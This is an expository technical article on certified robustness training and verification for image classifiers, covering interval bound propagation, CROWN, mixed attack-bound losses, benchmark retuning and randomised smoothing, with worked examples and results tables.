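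It gets harder when a unit is unstable, meaning that some perturbations in the ball switch it on and others switch it off. With ε at 0.6, the input to the first unit ranges from −0.2 to 2.2. A method called CROWN (another version goes by the name DeepPoly) encloses an unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here z is the unit's input. The slope s is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise, a choice that minimises the area between the lines. For this unit, the lower line is z and the upper line is about 0.92(z + 0.2).

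CROWN works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line, until only the inputs remain. In the example, this gives a lower bound of −0.9, again the true minimum, while IBP gives −1.7. Because the true minimum is negative, the network is vulnerable at this larger budget.

### Training on the bounds

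On most networks, IBP bounds are far too loose to prove anything. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the radius by between 10 and 100. IBP is still useful because training on the verified loss changes the network until the bounds become tight. After IBP training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues could prove with IBP alone that the error rate was at most 8.21%. A much slower verifier that looks for exact answers only lowered this bound to 8.05%.

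The network also becomes suited to IBP in particular, so how tight a bound is depends on the network as well as on the method. Zhang and colleagues found that an IBP-trained MNIST network had a provable error rate of 10.68% under IBP but 65.26% under CROWN, which is normally the tighter method. Linear bounds can be worse than intervals because the line s·z with slope 1 goes below zero when z is negative, while IBP's lower bound on a ReLU's output is never below zero.

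The difficult part is the start of training, when the bounds are still loose and the verified loss is enormous. Gowal and colleagues start with ε at 0, where the box is a single point and the verified loss equals the clean loss, and raise ε slowly to its target. They found this schedule necessary. They also mix in the clean loss:

loss = κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · verified loss

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5. A larger final κ generally favours clean accuracy over provable robustness.

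Zhang and colleagues wanted a tighter bound for this early stage, but full CROWN is too slow for large networks. Its lines depend on the limits l and u of every unstable unit, and it computes these with a separate backward calculation for each unit in each layer. Their method, CROWN-IBP, gets the limits of the hidden units from IBP and runs the backward calculation only for the final margins. The extra computation then grows with the number of classes (ten for CIFAR-10) instead of the number of hidden units. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, IBP shows that both units stay on, so CROWN-IBP gives the exact answer of +0.1.

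The verified part of the CROWN-IBP loss uses a weighted average of two bounds:

m = (1 − β) · m from IBP + β · m from CROWN-IBP

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In most of the CROWN-IBP paper's experiments, β, the weight on the tighter bound, falls from 1 to 0 as the perturbation size ε rises, so training begins on the tighter bound and ends on plain interval bound propagation (IBP). β stays at 1 throughout only for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

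### Why the loosest bounds train best

It is odd that a method should go to the trouble of computing a tighter bound and then give it up. But tighter bounds usually produce worse networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bound, at ε = 0.3:

| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
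|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, β kept at 1 | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

Tightness here is how much each bound can certify on an ordinarily trained network, summed over a range of ε. hBox uses intervals for unstable units and exact formulas for everything else. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between parallel lines.

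Because hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, it would certify at least as many images with whatever weights IBP training finds. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Training with hBox did worse, so gradient descent must be failing to find good weights.

Jovanović and colleagues trace this to two properties of the loss. One is **continuity**. Take a single unit that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses the lower line with slope 0 and gives a lower bound of 1. Just above w = 0, it switches to the line with slope 1, and the bound drops to w, which is nearly 0. If training reduces this bound starting from a positive w, it moves w towards 0. Once a step takes w below 0, the bound jumps back to 1 and the gradient is zero. The true minimum is 1 on both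 sides of w = 0, and IBP gives 1 for both.

The other property is **sensitivity**, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ divide by u − l at every unstable unit, so their bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree multiplies from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of 100 units each, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows a degree of up to 60,000 in the worst case. Such a function can have many poor local optima.

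Jovanović and colleagues systematically tried to repair the bounds, but none of their modified bounds beat IBP. Fixing the slope of CROWN's lower line at 1 for unstable units removes the switch described above but creates a new jump where a unit turns fully off. Removing that jump as well makes the bound much looser.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, leave the bounds alone and smooth the loss. They replace the loss at the weights θ with its average over random shifts of the weights:

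smoothed loss(θ) = average of loss(θ + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Averaging the loss turns its jumps into slopes and makes its local minima shallower. The result is sensitive to σ. On one small network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

They estimate the slope of this average in two ways. The slower way needs no gradients and compares the loss at θ + e and θ − e for many random shifts e. With this optimiser, CROWN gave better certified accuracy than IBP in all four MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings they tested. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss causes much of the paradox. They also checked every network with the same strong verifier, so a weak verifier can't explain the original ranking.

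IBP with ordinary gradients still beat smoothed CROWN at the larger perturbation sizes, for instance by 25.72% to 22.19% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is partly because the gradient-free optimiser is weak. Balauca and colleagues also suggest that large perturbations need the stronger regularisation that loose bounds provide, and they leave open whether other factors contribute to the paradox.

The faster way averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights, which only doubles the computation. It made CROWN the best training bound on five-layer networks at small perturbations. It remained impractical for the seven-layer networks common in this field, because CROWN requires too much computation there. As of August 2026, IBP-based training still gave the best results overall, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified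 Training*.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

IBP training requires the network to keep every range narrow, including ranges that contain combinations no real input can produce. This uses capacity that could have improved clean accuracy. Most recent methods therefore train on a loss between the adversarial loss and the verified loss. This loss may not be an upper bound on the robust loss, but any certificate is still valid because a separate verifier produces the proof after training.

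**SABR**, the method of Müller and colleagues, runs IBP on a small box around an attacked point instead of on the whole ball. It picks a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and sets the small box's radius to τ = λε. PGD finds a bad point, and SABR moves this point just far enough towards the original image for the small box to fit inside the ball:

x′ = projection of the attacked point onto the ball of radius ε − τ around x

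SABR loss = verified loss on the ball of radius τ around x′

In the worked example, suppose PGD finds the point (0.9, 0), and let λ be 0.5. The small box then has radius 0.05, and its centre moves to (0.95, 0). On this box, IBP gives each unit a lower bound of 0.85, so the margin's lower bound is 0. This is halfway between the true minimum of 0.1 and the bound of −0.1 that IBP gives on the full box.

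In this tiny network the error shrinks in proportion to λ, because both units stay on. In real networks it shrinks faster. Müller and colleagues prove that when the inputs to a ReLU layer are more often negative than positive, as they found in trained networks, the average output radius grows faster than in proportion to the input radius, so halving the input box more than halves the average output radius.

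De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that simple averaging works about as well. They compute an attack and a full IBP bound separately and combine them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

- **CC-IBP** averages the margins inside the loss: L( (1 − α) · margin under attack + α · IBP lower bound ).
- **MTL-IBP** averages the losses: (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · verified loss.
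- **Exp-IBP** averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives (adversarial loss)^(1−α) · (verified loss)^α.

In the worked example with α = 0.5, all three losses are about 0.69, but they differ much more when the IBP bound is loose. Suppose there are two classes, the margin under attack is 2 and the IBP bound is −10, so the adversarial loss is 0.127 and the verified loss is 10. With α = 0.01, the loss is 0.226 for MTL-IBP, 0.142 for CC-IBP and 0.133 for Exp-IBP. As α increases, a loose bound dominates the MTL-IBP loss much sooner than the other two, so MTL-IBP needs a smaller α. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance of clean and certified accuracy near α = 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP.

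They call a family of losses **expressive** if it meets these conditions:

- it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the verified loss at α = 1;
- it stays between those two losses for every α in between;
- it rises continuously as α rises.

SABR qualifies, with λ in the role of α. De Palma and colleagues argue that this freedom to move between attack and bound matters more than the particular formula. Their main evidence is that SABR and the three averages gave fairly similar results when each was carefully tuned. But Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned the methods over a wider range, found that SABR tends to be stronger where clean accuracy is high, while MTL-IBP tends to be stronger where certified accuracy is high.

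### Does the loss need to be accurate?

Müller and colleagues instead attributed SABR's success to its loss being closer to the true robust loss. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) took this idea further with a method called **TAPS**, which splits the network in two. IBP computes a box of possible hidden values at the end of the first part, and PGD then searches this box for the values that cause the highest loss in the second part. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. On a small network, the average error was about a fifth of SABR's.

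TAPS needs one extra device, because the point that PGD finds has no well-defined gradient with respect to the edges of the box. Mao and colleagues supply an artificial one. If the point lies on the lower edge, the whole gradient passes to that edge. The share falls in a straight line to zero at the middle of the box, and the upper edge works the same way. Training can then narrow the box and make the second part more robust at the same time. (In the worked example TAPS gains nothing. If the split comes after the hidden units, the second part is linear, and PGD goes straight to the impossible corner where both units equal 0.8.)

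De Palma and colleagues tested whether training losses that approximate the robust loss more accurately produce better networks. They trained networks with different values of α on part of CIFAR-10 and compared each training loss with a much tighter bound on the robust loss for 100 held-out images. The most accurate training loss did not always produce the best network. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best networks came from losses that were higher than the tighter bound, and at 8/255 they came from losses that were lower.

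The result at 2/255 is more convincing than the one at 8/255. The tighter bound is at or above the true robust loss, so a training loss above that bound, as at 2/255, is certainly too high. A loss somewhat below it, as at 8/255, might be close to the true value. Even so, the experiment is evidence against judging a training loss only by how closely it matches the true robust loss. The training loss also has to be easy to optimise and produce a network that a verifier can analyse.

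The newest variants change the attack side of the mixture. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network adversarially. Their loss, AD-CERT, then replaces the adversarial term of MTL-IBP with a comparison between the two networks:

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image ) + α · verified loss

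The student learns the teacher's probabilities instead of a single correct label, and the IBP term is unchanged. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) instead adds a term to CC-IBP that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. Both papers report better certified networks than the same kind of training without a teacher.

### Branch and bound

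Networks trained on a mixed loss are usually too complicated for IBP alone to certify. The standard tool is branch and bound, which starts with a bound that is quick to compute and splits the problem whenever the bound is inconclusive.

Suppose a margin equals ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1. CROWN uses the lower line with slope 0 and gets a lower bound of −0.4, which proves nothing. Branch and bound splits the ReLU into its two cases:

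- If x is at least 0, the ReLU equals x and the margin is 0.5x + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If x is at most 0, the ReLU equals 0 and the margin is −0.5x + 0.1, which is also at least 0.1.

Both cases are safe, so the input is certified. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting any case whose bound is still negative, and it runs attacks along the way. It stops when every case has a positive bound, which proves robustness for that input, or when an attack finds a counterexample. With unlimited time it always reaches one of the two, so researchers call it a complete verifier.

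In practice, verifiers often run out of time because the number of cases can double with every unstable unit. De Palma notes that they fail to produce proofs in a reasonable time on adversarially trained networks, even though those networks resist attacks well. According to Müller and colleagues, certified training leaves few unstable units, so verifiers have far fewer cases to check.

A stronger verifier also allows training with a smaller α. If the final proof relies on IBP, α must be large, which lowers clean accuracy. Branch and bound permits a smaller α because it can prove robustness in cases where IBP cannot. De Palma and colleagues found that α around 0.5 worked best at a perturbation radius of 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, while the best values at 2/255 were far smaller.

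## How much provable robustness do current methods reach?

De Palma reports some of the best certified networks to date, using student networks trained to reproduce the features in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained teacher. These features may be worth copying because the teacher classifies more images correctly than a certified network, with or without an attack. Teacher and student are both CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network used in most research on certified training. De Palma trained six networks with the teacher and six without, all with the CC-IBP loss, and gave the verifier up to 600 seconds per image.

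Besides CIFAR-10, the tests covered TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ImageNet64, a shrunken version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Images in both are 64 by 64 pixels. The averages were:

| Dataset and ε | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| | no | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
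| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | yes | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| | no | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | yes | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| | no | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | yes | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |
| | no | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |

The teacher improves clean accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points in every setting. It also improves certified accuracy by about a point at the smaller perturbation sizes, but gives no measurable gain at 8/255, where the margin of error is about half a point. SABR and MTL-IBP showed no significant gain at 8/255 either.

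A better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most the gap between the last two columns, which is about six points at 2/255 but only 1.4 points at 8/255. At 8/255, AutoAttack breaks nearly every correctly classified image that lacks a proof, so certified accuracy there is low because the networks are vulnerable.

### Robust networks that nobody can verify

The teachers have the opposite problem. De Palma compared one student from each setting with its teacher, measuring certified accuracy on only the first 500 test images:

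| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy (500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
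| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

At 2/255 the teacher classifies 73.26% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier can prove robustness on only 1.2%. Its accuracy under a perfect attacker could be almost anywhere between those figures. The student's clean accuracy is 6.7 points lower and its robust accuracy 2.6 points lower, but the verifier can prove robustness on most of the images the student classifies correctly. The tradeoff is much worse at 8/255, where the student's clean accuracy is 23 points lower than the teacher's.

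The first 500 images are enough to compare a teacher with its student, but not to estimate either network's certified accuracy. The ImageNet64 student scores 5.6% on them and 13.96% on the full set of 50,000. A random sample of 500 would almost never differ that much from the full set, so these images must be unusually hard.

Some adversarially trained networks can be verified on some images. The TinyImageNet teacher has proofs for 17.4% of the images, more than half as many as its student. Melis and colleagues put the certified accuracy of their own teachers at about zero, but only because the verifier found no proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. With a true certified accuracy of 17.4%, ten random images would all fail about 15% of the time.

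### Copying outputs instead of features

Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains students to match the teacher's class probabilities. It reached 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255, and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. These figures are all slightly higher than De Palma's, but AD-CERT's clean accuracy is lower, at 79.21%, 53.69% and 40.06% respectively.

Melis and colleagues also reran De Palma's method in their own code, with the same teacher, training settings and verifier as AD-CERT. There, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points (65.20% against 59.80%). They suggest that De Palma's loss constrains the network too much because it applies interval bounds to the imitation term as well as to the classification loss.

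The difference in this comparison probably comes more from tuning than from the two losses. De Palma's method had scored 64.60% with a teacher chosen to suit it, but the rerun used AD-CERT's teacher and settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might close the gap. At 8/255, the best published results differ by 0.32 points, and the two figures that Melis and colleagues give for AD-CERT differ by 0.24.

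### What better tuning does for older methods

Several of the gains reported for new methods shrink when the older methods are tuned as carefully. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) implemented the main certified training methods in one codebase, tuned them all systematically and checked them with the same verifier.

They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Some implementations used different statistics for the attack and the clean loss, so the two losses in effect came from different networks. Many published settings also overfitted the training data, and stronger regularisation corrected this.

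Most methods improved, and the older ones often improved more. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 93.10% to 93.80% for plain IBP and from 93.62% to 93.95% for TAPS, so TAPS's lead fell from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points.

Comparing methods at a single setting each can still mislead, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers may differ in which they favour. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole trade-off curves. Each curve contains the settings that no other setting of the same method beats on both accuracies.

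To find a curve, they ran 300 tuning trials for each method on each benchmark, with an optimiser that used earlier results to choose the next setting. The settings included the learning rate, the training schedule, the strength of the attack and the weights in the loss. The search used fast bounds to estimate certified accuracy, and a full verifier then checked the settings on the curve, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

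The table compares CTBench's CIFAR-10 results with points that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their curves. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CTBench, 2/255 | Retuned, 2/255 | CTBench, 8/255 | Retuned, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
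| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

The newer losses, SABR and MTL-IBP, are clearly better than IBP at 2/255, even after retuning. CROWN-IBP gained the most, nearly nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy, partly because Kaulen and colleagues restored the gradual shift from clean loss to verified loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary.

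At 8/255, all four methods contributed points to the best combined curve. In CTBench, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at this radius is only 0.13 points higher than IBP's, but its clean accuracy is almost six points higher. Tuning IBP also removes most of the gap in clean accuracy. Another IBP setting on Kaulen and colleagues' curve has 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, both within two points of MTL-IBP's.

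Retuning also weakens the case for using teachers. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues' best MTL-IBP setting reaches 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy without a teacher, which is about two and a half points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT at nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a retuned SABR network reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, very close to De Palma's averages. Adding a teacher to the better settings might still help, but nobody has shown this yet.

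### Tuning on the test set

Most of these scores are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at test results. A setting can then score best partly because it happens to suit the test images. De Palma also chose settings this way, to keep the comparison with earlier work fair.

Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set for their main results, then checked how much this mattered. They repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, and used the test set only for the final evaluation. The new curves were worse than the test-tuned ones throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of this drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

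If every method benefits equally, the scores are inflated but the ranking stays the same. But a search with 300 trials has more chances to find a setting that scores well by luck than a researcher who tries a few settings by hand. Kaulen and colleagues also trained each setting only once during the search, and repeated training runs varied by up to half a point. They therefore count smaller differences as ties, which makes IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP equal in certified accuracy at 8/255 in CTBench.

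### Progress since 2020

RobustBench lists a CROWN-IBP network from 2020 with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT reached 35.84% provable accuracy in 2026, only 3.6 points higher, after a long series of new loss functions. Clean accuracy rose by nine points over the same period. The best accuracy under attack on RobustBench rose from 65.87% for a 2020 entry to 73.71%.

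Progress has been much faster for small perturbations. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 53.97% for CROWN-IBP in 2020 to 65.08% for AD-CERT. On MNIST there is little left to gain. At ε = 0.1, AD-CERT has 99.25% clean and 98.53% certified accuracy, while ordinary training of the same architecture gives 99.50% clean accuracy and no guarantee.

### Why large perturbations are still hard

Network size is a likely reason for the gap between the leaderboard and certified networks. The leaderboard's 73.71% comes from a very large residual network trained with 300 million synthetic images. De Palma's CNN7 teacher, which also trained on attacked images, reaches 41.62%. The student, trained for provability, scores another five points lower, and failed proofs lower the result by little more than one point. Most of the gap is therefore present before any training for provability.

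But enlarging a certified network doesn't seem to work nearly as well. Kaulen and colleagues ran their search on narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions of CNN7 at 2/255. The version with twice the width did very well, but more than half of the best settings for SABR used the standard network, and a few of the best settings for other methods used a network with only five layers. This was a preliminary test with a time limit of 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured small networks. Depth is a further problem because the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers.

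**Over-regularisation** means that training for tight interval bounds restricts the network too much. Mao and colleagues measure it using a linear approximation of the network around each input, dividing the radius of the best possible bound by the radius of the IBP bound. In the earlier example with two hidden units, where IBP did not account for x₂ cancelling, the ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Training can raise the ratio to 1 only by removing such cancellations, which limits the functions the network can compute.

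Mao and colleagues found that at small perturbation sizes, the networks with the lowest ratios had the highest certified accuracy. At large sizes, the ratios were generally much higher, and the networks with the lowest ratios no longer had the highest certified accuracy. This fits the results at 8/255, where less regularisation raises clean accuracy but not certified accuracy. These findings don't show how to relax the constraint without losing the proofs.

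IBP training may also switch off too many hidden units, but the evidence is mixed. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active units than IBP but were more accurate. At ε = 0.3, they had more active units and were again more accurate. On CIFAR-10 at the larger perturbation size, none of the certified methods kept more units active.

De Palma suggests that the limits of ReLU networks explain the lack of progress at 8/255. The main evidence is that SortNet, a 2022 network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, has 40.39% certified accuracy there, so 36% is not a ceiling for the dataset. But the best certified ReLU networks all rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), so this evidence doesn't show whether the obstacle is ReLU networks themselves or training them with interval bounds.

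For each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified networks were provably robust at ε = 0.3. All six were provably robust on 9,180 images, and none were on 452. If the failures had been independent, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that some images may be inherently hard to certify, and propose training on easier images first. But all six training methods use interval bounds, which could also explain the shared failures.

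### The cost of a proof

Verification time matters more at small perturbation sizes, where many images are robust but hard to prove robust. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues' verifier took 47 seconds per image on average at 2/255 and 12 seconds at 8/255, on a modern data-centre GPU. Checking all the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took about 1,300 hours. De Palma needed about 12 days to verify an ImageNet64 network that had taken about four days to train.

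A small number of hard-to-verify images take up much of this time. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100, the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell to 208 hours and the trade-off curve hardly changed. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to prove robustness for a few more images.

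Full verification took too much compute to run on every trial, so Kaulen and colleagues' search relied on fast bounds. For the final MTL-IBP settings at 8/255, the rank correlation between these bounds and the full verifier's results was 0.98. At 2/255 it was only 0.33 across ten settings, so the search may have passed over better networks.

A robustness proof for one image does not cover the next image a deployed system receives. De Palma accepts that branch and bound is too slow to check each new input in real time.

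### Larger images and newer architectures

The largest images in these experiments are 64 by 64 pixels. On ImageNet64, certified accuracy has risen from 6.13% with the original IBP method to about 14% with De Palma's method. The perturbation limit in those tests is 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet. A 224 by 224 photograph also has about twelve times as many pixels for an attacker to change.

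Provable robustness is also mostly untested on newer architectures. The main results of De Palma, Melis and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues all come from CNN7, which has no attention layers. Adversarial training has been used on transformers, and RobustBench includes a vision transformer with 91.73% clean accuracy and 57.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though without any proof. A certified transformer would need useful bounds on attention, which multiplies computed values together, so errors in the range calculated for one value can enlarge errors in the range for another.

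## What do random noise and limits on sensitivity guarantee?

Interval bounds are impractical for large networks and full-size photographs. Randomised smoothing avoids them by treating the network as a black box. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the majority vote, and derives a guarantee from how lopsided the vote is. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed this as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. Their procedure works as follows:

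1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the training images, and train a network on them.
2. To certify a new image, classify 100 noisy copies of it and note the most common class.
3. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that class. Using fresh copies keeps the first guess from biasing the count.
4. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the probability that the network gives this class to a random noisy copy. The bound may be wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
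5. If p is above ½, return the class with a certified l2 radius of R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58, so no perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.58 can change the majority class.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, its typical length is 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, which is 24 times the certified radius. Step 1 is needed because an ordinarily trained network has not learned to classify images this noisy. But the guarantee comes from the vote, so training on noise alone does not provide one.

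### Why a lopsided vote gives a radius

Suppose an attacker shifts the image x by δ. The noisy copies then come from a cloud centred on x + δ instead of x, and the two clouds overlap. We know only that the network assigns "cat" to at least 99% of the original cloud. The proof uses the worst network consistent with this fact, the one that assigns "cat" to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

The worst network gives a label other than "cat" to the points where the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original's is highest. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst network is therefore a linear classifier, which labels everything up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ as "cat" and everything beyond it as something else. For the "cat" side to include 99% of the original cloud, the boundary must lie 2.33σ,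 or 0.58, from x.

After the shift, the worst network's share of votes for "cat" is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

For the linear classifier, a shift of 0.4 leaves 77% of the votes, and a shift of 0.58 leaves exactly half. Every other network consistent with the original vote keeps at least as large a share under the same shifts. A radius of 0.58 is also the largest that anyone can prove from the vote alone, because the network might be that linear classifier.

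The full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability: R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound for the top class and p_B an upper bound for every other class. Step 5 assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this assumption certifies nothing when the top class has half the probability or less. With σ = 1, a top class at 0.45 and a runner-up at 0.2, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.36.

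### What the vote can't do

Even if all 100,000 votes agree, p can't exceed 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. At σ = 0.25, this limits the radius to about 0.95. A million unanimous votes would raise the limit only to 1.09, so certifying large radii requires more noise.

More noise makes the images harder to classify but allows certificates at larger radii. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Gaussian training on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy is 81.3%, and certified accuracy is 50.0% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1. At σ = 1, clean accuracy falls to 51.5%, but certified accuracy at radius 1 rises to 23.8%. Eventually, adding noise shrinks the radii. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that if a class occupies a limited region, wide noise lands mostly outside it, so the majority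 vote goes to another class.

The guarantee is also limited because it is measured in the l2 norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image by 2.7/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.58, so a radius of 0.58 protects against l-infinity changes of only about 2.7/255. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the same radius covers only 0.4/255, although Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise.

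Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the vote, with a calibration step that turns its predictions into radii. Predicting a class without a certificate is much faster. With 100 votes, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie, even with a perturbation inside the certified radius.

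### Training for a larger radius

The certified radius depends on how consistently the network classifies noisy copies, so later methods train for consistency. SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier during training. The majority vote has no useful gradient, so the attack follows the gradient of the average class probabilities over a few noisy copies. MACER uses no attack, and its loss directly rewards larger certified radii. Consistency regularisation penalises divergence between the prediction on each noisy copy and the average prediction. CAT-RS treats images differently according to how confidently the network classifies their noisy copies.

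Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The last column gives the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero.

| Training | Accuracy at radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
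| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |
| Easy images only | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0.760 |

The last row shows a method that Sun and colleagues built to discredit the metric in the last column. It discards images that are hard for the network, samples the easiest ones more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. It achieved the best average radius in the table. On ImageNet, the same method reproduced between 85% and 97% of the best method's improvement over Gaussian training.

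The average rewards this because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much radius as raising it from 0.5 to about 0.78 on a hard one. An image with p below ½ contributes nothing, so a method can give up on it without lowering the average. In a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average radius of about 1.9, compared with about 1.3 for one that gets 90% of the noisy copies right on every image.

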